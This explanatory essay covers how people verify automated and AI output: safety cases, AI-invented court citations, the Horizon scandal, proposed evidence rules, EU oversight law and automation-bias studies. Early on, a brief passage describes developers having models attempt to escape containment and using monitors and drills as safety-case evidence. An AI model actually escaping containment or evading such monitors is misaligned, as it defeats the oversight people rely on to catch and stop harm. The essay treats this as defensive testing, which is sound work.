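When no single proof or test is enough, an engineer has to explain why the combined evidence justifies going ahead. A safety case does this in writing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain made them compulsory for offshore platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

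A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on evidence. A developer might claim that a model cannot cause serious harm during training. It could support this with two narrower claims, that the model has no way to reach the internet and that, if it did, monitors would alert people in time to stop it. Failed attempts to break out during testing would support the first of these, and successful drills would support the second. A critic can then challenge a specific step, for example by asking whether anyone ran the drills at night.

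AI developers have started to borrow the method. In August 2026 OpenAI held its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs to study how its models behaved and to test its safeguards. After another pause in September, it resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

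Some of the evidence resembles a test to failure, like the one in which Airbus broke an A380 wing. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the systems that contain them. If they fail, that shows the barriers can hold those models, but the next model may be better at escaping, whereas other A380 wings are essentially the same as the one Airbus tested.

OpenAI's advisory group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. For Level A aviation software, the checker need only be someone other than the author, so an internal reviewer can be independent in that sense. But a safety case is an argument for going ahead, usually written by people who want to go ahead, and its value depends on a reviewer willing to reject it.

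A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unresolved. The company acting as independent adviser had supported the safety case without reading the reports behind it.

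## Verification in law

The independent adviser on the Nimrod supported a safety case without reading the reports behind it. Peter LoDuca, a New York lawyer, made a similar mistake in March 2023, when he signed a court filing without reading the cases it cited or verifying anything else in it. His colleague Steven Schwartz had researched the filing with ChatGPT, and several of the cases did not exist. LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that the contents were true. He later testified that he had read the filing for "flow" and large grammatical errors, as Judge Castel records in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023).

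A search on a free website would have exposed the invented cases in minutes. Checking a computer's records of past events or a program's recommendation about a person is much harder, and the law is less clear about what such a check involves.

### Checking a citation

The filing relied on *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339, supposedly a federal appeals court decision from 2019. The numbers work like an address: volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, page 1339. To verify a citation like this, somebody has to establish five things:

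1. There is a decision at that address.
2. Its name, court and date are the ones given. The *Varghese* address belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, which came from a different court.
3. Any quoted words appear in it.
4. It supports the point. The fake *Varghese* opinion cited a real case, *In re Rimstat*, on bankruptcy, but *Rimstat* is about penalties for lawyers' misconduct.
5. No later decision has overturned it.

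A computer can do most of the checking. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million on record. Commercial services flag decisions that later courts have set aside. But someone still has to read the case to know whether it supports the point it is cited for, and Hicks adds that only a lawyer who knows the client will notice an argument that concedes too much.

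The opposing side has good reason to repeat these steps, because a bad citation weakens its opponent's case. (Irving and colleagues hoped that the same incentive would lead AI debaters to expose each other's errors.) In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers reported that they could not find seven of the cases. Castel searched too, then ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca filed excerpts that Schwartz had collected, and the clerk of the appeals court confirmed that the court had never decided *Varghese*.

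Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it. He trusted ChatGPT over his own search because he did not believe it could invent a case, and he supposed that this one might be unpublished or hard to get hold of. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and, as LawNext's *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (2023) reports, made them write to the judges whom ChatGPT had named as authors of the fake opinions.

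### England, and errors by judges

In an English housing case against the London Borough of Haringey, lawyers for the claimant, Frederick Ayinde, cited five cases that did not exist. Regan (2025), in *The insider*, notes that there is no accepted explanation of where they came from. The council's lawyers could not find the cases and asked for copies, but the other side dismissed the problem as minor citation errors. The judge ordered Ayinde's lawyers to pay part of the council's costs.

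In *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), the High Court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, even when somebody else did the research. Two senior judges considered the two cases together in June 2025. In the claim against the bank, 18 of 45 cited authorities did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research by his own client, who had used AI. The judges decided against contempt proceedings but referred the lawyers to their regulators, and warned that the worst cases could go to the police.

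The warning did not end the problem. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from 2026 and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a dispute over $21 million, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI system had invented and attributed to a senior judge. A Crown prosecutor also cited a non-existent case to the High Court, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). The reference apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, so a lawyer may rely on AI without meaning to.

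Courts are a weaker safeguard when they make the error themselves. In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out false material in them. Both later explained that staff had used AI and that the drafts had gone out without the usual checks. Wingate's order, which blocked restrictions on teaching about diversity, named the wrong parties, quoted legislation that did not exist and relied on statements from fictitious people. He called the errors clerical. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an appeals court disagreed in October 2026, set aside his later injunction and ordered the case reassigned to another judge.

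Those parties could afford lawyers who read the rulings closely. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order that the husband's lawyer had drafted, and two of the cases it cited were fictitious. An appeals court threw the order out in 2025 after the wife appealed, but it would probably have stood if she had been unable to appeal.

### What the count can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which courts found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The count fell from 462 in the first quarter of that year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and stood at 117 partway through the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI tools, and he doesn't think the total is very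 large, all things considered.

The fall may be real, but the latest figures are too low because some decisions enter the database late. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 cases in the database on 12 October, 150 more than about six weeks earlier. If the quarterly figures count cases by decision date, at most 117 of the added cases were decided in the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were decided earlier.

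The database also leaves out errors that nobody noticed or that no judge wrote about. The company LawDistrict classed 53% of the documented errors as invented cases and 26% as misdescriptions of real ones, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*. Invented cases are much easier to catch, so it doesn't follow that AI invents cases twice as often as it misdescribes them.

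Better models could therefore reduce the database's count without reducing the number of errors. Suppose courts catch half of all invented cases but only a tenth of misdescribed ones. If models invent 400 fewer cases and misdescribe 400 more, the database would record 200 fewer invented cases and 40 more misdescribed ones. The count would fall by 160, although judges would be reading as many bad citations as before.

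No one knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the count cannot give an error rate. It is better evidence of who gets caught. Of the 1,492 American entries in October, Vaquill counted 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026.

### Sanctions and proof

Penalties vary widely. In the American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found a median payment of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. Only 116 of the 587 entries recorded a professional sanction. A judge in Massachusetts barred one lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before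 it for six months. The court indicated that the penalties might have been lighter if the lawyers had admitted using AI when they first tried to correct the filing. Castel made a similar point in 2023.

Professional rules differ in how much checking they require. Under the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance, the amount depends on the tool and the task. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions that one state's court rules now require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. The stricter rule is easier to apply and probably wiser. The same article cites research published in 2025 that found error rates of 17% to 33% in research tools sold to lawyers. Newer tools may do better, but a lawyer cannot identify a wrong citation from the tool's brand name.

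Courts could ask lawyers to certify that they have checked AI output, but a certificate proves little. Charlotin records an Indiana case in which a man representing himself got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained more invented material. Even a genuine check can fail if the wrong version is filed. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Florida lawyer who said he had removed the invented cases from an AI draft, but the uncorrected draft still went to the court. Hopkins wants approval to apply to a specific version of a document, so that any later change is visible.

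Attaching a copy of each cited decision to the final filing, with the relevant passage marked, would be better proof that a lawyer checked the citations. But a court rarely needs such proof, because it can repeat the check. If every case exists and supports the argument, the judge has no reason to care how the lawyer checked.

### Horizon and the presumption about computers

A court cannot repeat what a computer did years earlier. English courts instead presume that the computer was working properly at the time unless there is evidence that it was not.

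In criminal cases, an act of 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly before they relied on its records, but the test was not very demanding. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that the tills had been working. The Law Commission, which advises on reform, concluded that the requirement served little useful purpose, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Courts went back to the older presumption that a computer was working properly.

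At about the same time, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu ran for it. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that relied on Horizon data.

Faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could make a branch appear to have lost money. In 2015, for example, a branch moved £8,000 in cash and the system recorded the transfer four times, leaving an apparent gap of £24,000. A High Court judge ruled in 2019 that faults of this kind could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 former sub-postmasters in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024.

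Under the presumption, defendants needed evidence they had little chance of getting. A subpostmaster could say that the figures were wrong, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs, and the Post Office often failed to disclose what it knew. She could not challenge the presumption without the logs, but she had trouble arguing that she needed them unless she already had a reason to doubt Horizon.

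The legal presumption that computers work correctly made it easier for the Post Office to treat Horizon's figures as proof, but it was only part of the cause of the wrongful convictions. The Post Office broke its existing duty to disclose evidence that helped the defence, and it might have broken a stricter rule too. Many subpostmasters also pleaded guilty, some to avoid a more serious charge, so nobody tested the evidence against them at trial.

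It is also a statistical mistake to judge a particular result by the computer's general reliability. A computer that nearly always works can still give unreliable evidence of an unusual event. Suppose that 14,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and that the software wrongly shows a large loss once in 10,000 balances. It is right 99.99% of the time, yet it produces about 17 false losses a year. If theft causes another 17, the chance that a large loss is the subpostmaster's fault rather than the computer's is 50%.

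In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases that computers work correctly. One difficulty is deciding which evidence a new rule should cover. Almost every prosecution involves a computer, and if prosecutors had to prove that every phone had stored its text messages correctly, trials would take far longer for little benefit. A rule limited to disputed calculations would have covered Horizon without creating that problem.

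The Post Office could have checked Horizon's figure against records from outside the system, such as bank statements or a count of the cash deliveries. Investigators could also have searched the error logs for that branch and date. Evidence that the system worked well across the country would not have proved that anyone had checked the figure.

### Proposed Rule 707

In American federal courts, an expert witness who relies on AI must satisfy Rule 702, which requires reliable methods, but the rule does not clearly apply when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works.

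A proposed Rule 707 would apply standards similar to those for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence. The side offering the evidence would have to show that it helps the court, rests on sufficient data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case. This places the burden on the side that usually has the information, which the English presumption that computers work properly did not do in the Horizon cases.

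Some public commenters thought the rule premature, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases. Many complained that the first draft's phrase, "machine-generated" evidence, covered too much. The committee's May 2026 redraft covers only artificial intelligence and requires notice to the other side. Under the redraft, the party offering the evidence will ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

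No expert can give a full explanation of that kind for a large neural network. An expert could report how often the system had been right in independent tests on similar material, and some commenters thought such tests should be enough without an expert. Courts will probably have to accept something like this if they are to admit such evidence at all. Proof of a check would then be the test results, an account of how closely the test material resembled the evidence in the case, and a record showing that the police used the tested version.

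The redraft would probably not have helped the subpostmasters, because it defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and an accounting program that adds up transactions hardly fits that definition. The committee excluded ordinary software in response to a fair complaint that the rule was too broad, but this also excluded the kind of program behind Britain's worst case.

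Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not close to becoming law. The committee did not recommend adopting it, and in June 2026 the body above it sent it back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee scheduled a meeting with technical experts for October. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

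### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The earlier date applies to the uses listed above.

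Article 14 lists what the people who oversee a system must be able to do, but it does not specify how to prove that they can. The last column below gives one possible test for each clause.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Give the overseer cases of a kind the system handles badly and see whether they know |
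| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Plant wrong outputs among ordinary ones and count how many the overseer accepts |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Ask what a given score means for this applicant, and what it does not |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Look for past overrides and check whether they took effect |
| (e) | Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Hold an unannounced drill and time it |

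Article 14 is mostly about design, so a system could comply even if its overseer accepted every output, as long as the overseer could have rejected them. Green similarly criticized rules that merely preserve officials' discretion.

Clause (b) requires that people be able to remain aware of a bias, but awareness may not enable them to resist it. A driver can know she is tired and still fall asleep. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, object more generally that the approach assumes people can oversee algorithms effectively.

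Clause (c) depends on what can be interpreted. Developers can explain that a score of 70 means that about 70 in 100 similar applicants repaid their loans, but they may be unable to explain why a particular applicant scored 70, because large networks are opaque.

The power to override in clause (d) may have little effect if people get into trouble for using it. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, argues that workplaces penalise the person who overrides the system, and complains that nobody says exactly who should do the job or how. Her opinion piece does not measure how common this is. Still, an employer who counts closed cases per hour gives staff a reason to accept the system's output, even if they have written authority to override it.

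Clause (e) suits a machine that can stop in a safe state. It is harder to apply to an AI agent that has paid half of a company's suppliers, emailed the others and cancelled some orders. Stopping the agent at that point might do more harm than letting it finish, unless someone had planned how to reverse each step. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to run largely on their own.

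The Act is much more specific about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's log must identify those people. The log cannot prove that they checked properly, but a court can use it to find out whom to question. The Act thus requires the clearest record of verification for outputs that are either right or wrong and that people can often check by other means, such as looking at a passport.

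### Decisions by machine alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

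Companies can try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by splitting a decision between them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a loan applicant's credit score, and a lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a person makes the final decision, if the score in practice settles the outcome.

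This ruling makes the reviewer's actual behaviour matter. A lender that refuses nearly everyone below a certain score will struggle to show that its staff make the decisions. But "strongly" has no numerical threshold, and a reliable score ought to influence a lender strongly. Courts will have to distinguish a clerk who agrees with the score after considering the application from one who agrees without considering it, even though both would refuse the same applicants.

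In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court considered what an applicant can learn. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. This is also one of the things Lazar thinks the powerful should be able to explain. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

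Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged suspected fraud, and said that its employees had reviewed the cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic, partly because it had not made clear how qualified they were. Under this approach, a company has to produce evidence of the review, and naming the department that did it is not enough.

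Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can add detail by regulation. The act also lets organisations fully automate more decisions than before if they offer safeguards, such as the chance to contest the result, with tighter limits on sensitive data. Hopkins notes that government guidance connects meaningful oversight with enough expertise, time and authority. Time is the easiest of these to measure. A caseworker who approves a forty-page file nine seconds after opening it has not read it, but a longer delay does not prove that a file was read.

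California's privacy regulations define human involvement more precisely. From January 2027, a business that uses software for certain significant decisions avoids the rules on automated decisions only if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The requirement to consider other information is particularly useful, because a person who reads only the machine's output can add little to it. California also adopted a law in September 2026 aimed at dismissals decided by AI alone.

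Any rule against AI-only dismissals will depend on what an employer must show afterwards. Suppose a delivery company's software recommends dismissing a driver for repeated lateness. A manager's login and a ticked box prove only that someone used the system. The employer would have better evidence if she had written, before deciding, that she had phoned the depot and learned that the van had broken down twice, because she would have had to look beyond the software to know that. She might still dismiss him, so a check can be genuine without leading to an override.

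### When there is nothing to look up

Anyone can check whether a citation is correct on the day a lawyer files it. Whether money was really missing from a post office was also a question of fact, but the people who held the records had an interest in one answer. A credit score is harder to check because, like a defendant's risk score, it is a forecast about one person, and the outcome is not yet known when the bank decides.

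Courts can judge a lawyer's checking by its result, but they have to judge a loan officer's mainly by how she did it. That is a weaker basis for enforcement, because an organisation can look careful by lengthening its forms, making reviewers wait before they click, and having an AI system write different reasons for each case. A judge reading the file would find it hard to tell this from real thought.

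A person can check some parts of an automated decision. A loan officer can find out whether the three missed payments on file belong to the applicant or to someone with the same name, whether the software received the right income, and whether the lender's policy allows the score to be used for this kind of loan. She cannot verify that the applicant has a 70% chance of repaying. If the law required a record of the checks she can make, with the documents attached, a court could repeat them, much as Castel repeated the search for *Varghese*. The officer would still have to decide what to do about an applicant whose data were correct but whose score was 49 when the lender required 50.

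## Do human reviewers notice machine errors?

Researchers can measure how often people accept a machine's errors by planting errors in its advice and counting how many the reviewers miss. Ordinary records don't provide this count, since a loan officer's file doesn't show how many wrong scores she would have accepted. Researchers also need a comparison group that works without the machine, because people make mistakes on their own too.

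In an early experiment, reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students watched gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to mention, while students without it noticed 97%. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that psychologists call this kind of miss an error of omission, and following wrong advice an error of commission. Students with the aid followed its wrong advice about 65% of the time, although reliable gauges in front of them contradicted it.

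Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on how people use automation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found complacency and bias in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions did not prevent them. In their explanation, people with several things to do neglect whatever seems to need the least attention, such as a machine that is nearly always right. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) adds that language models present advice in fluent prose, which makes it more credible than a warning light.

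### Biased advice on hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants twelve times. The recruiters earned more if the applicant they chose did well at arithmetic, and the bankers earned more if their applicant returned more of the money lent.

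About a third of the professionals decided without a program's help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a program that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last two groups which kind of program they had, and warned the last group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory program as much as the fair one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, but those who used the discriminatory program favoured men and also turned against Italians. The fair program removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans.

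These people did not defer blindly to the machine. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the behaviour algorithm aversion, meaning a reluctance to take a machine's advice. The machine's influence was small but still enough to reverse the direction of the discrimination.

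The experiment also tested whether participants cared more about fairness than about money, which is separate from their ability to spot errors. In the researchers' own checks, the discriminatory program predicted performance with about 91% accuracy, compared with about 85% for the fair one. Most participants would have earned more by always following either program than they did by deciding for themselves, so they had to put fairness ahead of earnings to reject the biased advice.

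An American hiring experiment found much closer agreement between people and AI. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. With the biased recommendations, their choices mirrored the bias. Four of the five candidates had equal credentials, which may explain the difference, since following the AI's recommendations seems to have no downside when candidates are otherwise equal.

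### Physicians with faulty advice

Medical trials usually use cases with right answers, so they measure error detection more directly. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Working alone, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them how the model had read the X-ray did not restore it.

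Experience helps reviewers notice machine errors, but even experienced reviewers miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists graded 46% of mammograms correctly, and the least experienced 20%. When it was right, the figures were 82% and 80%. The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure how well they would have done alone.

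In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All had 20 hours of training in the use of AI, which is meant partly to make doctors careful with its answers. Yet those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those whose advice did not. Both groups had the training, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

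The share of wrong AI advice that doctors accept depends heavily on which cases a researcher counts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, and those 23 were only 3% of all 736 decisions. But in most of the 736, the AI was right or the physician was already wrong. In the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 17 times (35%).

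Physicians gave up their own answer much more often when they thought a source supported the wrong one (15 of 23 cases) than when they saw no support (2 of 25). Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad sources at random, so physicians who were already unsure may have been more inclined to see support. The study also had no group that simply answered twice, and some people would have corrected themselves on a second look.

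*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathology experts who used AI advice to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in a sample. The experts switched to the AI's side of an important threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. They switched from right to wrong in 38 assessments, about 7% of the total, and from wrong to right in 29, so on that measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure did not change how often experts made the harmful switches, but it seemed to make their estimates worse.

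### Puzzles, agents and code

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had set up the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random.

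People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on about half the puzzles and followed 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them. They were also more confident than the people who worked alone.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's harm, because people working alone also got most of these puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. People opened the chatbot on only 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If having it available made no difference on the rest, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points where they used it. That assumption is reasonable because, in a second experiment with 485 people, those who hardly used the chatbot did about as well as people without one.

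AI agents give people a plan or a series of actions to judge. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people use an agent for everyday tasks and varied how much the participants took part in planning and execution. People easily put too much trust in plans that merely looked plausible. Taking part in execution could help because it made mistakes easier to see.

Experiments on code have mixed results. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry and colleagues studied 47 people and found that those with an assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval and colleagues gave 58 students a programming task and found that those with an assistant introduced serious security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one. Both studies used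 early assistants. Their participants also wrote code with the assistant, so its output was harder to separate from their own work than a finished change submitted for review would be.

### Better than either alone?

A reviewer who misses many errors may still improve a machine's results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

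People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

Two experiments in the analysis used an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

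This result gives reason to doubt that ordinary reviewers will correct machines that outperform them. Later medical trials are consistent with this. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians using GPT-4 did no better at diagnosis than physicians with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone did very well in the same trial. The pooled experiments, however, date from 2020 to mid-2023, and in more than 95% of the systems the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and machines separate parts of the task, which may well be a better arrangement.

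### When review adds errors

Reviewers can hurt accuracy because they overturn good outputs as well as bad ones. Suppose that a machine gets a share e of its outputs wrong, and that reviewers correct a share d of the wrong outputs and spoil a share f of the good ones. After review, the share of wrong outputs is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose a machine gets 2% of 10,000 decisions wrong, and reviewers catch half of its errors but wrongly overturn 1% of its correct decisions. The reviewers correct 100 of the machine's 200 errors but introduce 98 new ones, leaving 198. If the machine's error rate falls to 0.5%, the same reviewers correct 25 of its 50 errors but introduce about 100 new ones. That leaves about 125 errors, two and a half times as many as the machine made.

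Review reduces the number of errors only if the machine's error rate is greater than f ÷ (d + f), where d is the share of errors that reviewers catch and f is the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. For reviewers who catch about half of the errors and overturn one correct decision in 100, this threshold is just under 2%. They could improve on a more accurate machine by being more careful about what they overturn. If they still caught half of the errors but overturned only one correct decision in 1,000, they would reduce the errors of a machine that makes 50 in 10,000 decisions to about 35.

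In both the bird and hotel review experiments, the AI made 27 errors per 100 answers. People reduced the errors to 10 in the bird experiment, so they must have corrected at least 17. In the hotel review experiment the errors rose to 31, so people introduced four more errors than they corrected.

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. With the better machine, reviewers make about four correct decisions wrong for each error they fix, so review is still worthwhile if a missed error does more than about four times as much harm as a wrongly changed decision. In medicine, an unnecessary second scan does much less harm than a missed tumour. In bail decisions, people disagree about which error is worse.

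The calculation also assumes that reviewers correct every error they notice, and that they stay equally alert when errors are rare. The second assumption is probably false. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewers who rarely see errors are likely to miss a larger share of them, though they may also overturn fewer good outputs.

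An organisation can do better by reviewing fewer decisions. Suppose that some warning sign, such as missing data or a disagreement between two records, picks out 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions, and that these contain 80% of the machine's errors. The same reviewers then have far fewer good decisions to spoil:

| Machine's error rate | Errors with no review | Errors if people review everything | Errors if people review the 1,000 flagged decisions |
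|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 198 | 128 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 125 | 40 |

Reviewers would also have ten times as long for each case. But these benefits depend on the warning sign picking out decisions that are more likely to be wrong. If the 1,000 flagged decisions were no worse than the rest, reviewing them would raise the better machine's errors from 50 to about 57. A machine's own confidence is a risky warning sign, as the Sleipner A accident showed. Checking a small random sample of the unflagged decisions would show whether the sign was missing many errors.

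### What makes people notice more

Wolfe's result suggests planting errors so that reviewers meet them more often. Airports do something like this by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. But people who expect more errors also tend to report more that do not exist, so planting errors can raise f along with d. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, planted failures during training instead. Engineering students who had experienced a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that it could fail, though even they did not check everything they should have.

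Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people accepted fewer wrong recommendations with this and similar interruptions than with explanations, though they liked the most effective versions least. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded their own opinion first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so they caught more of its errors but also rejected more of its correct advice. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which doctors improved whether they consulted AI before or after forming a view, but did not clearly beat the AI alone in either case.

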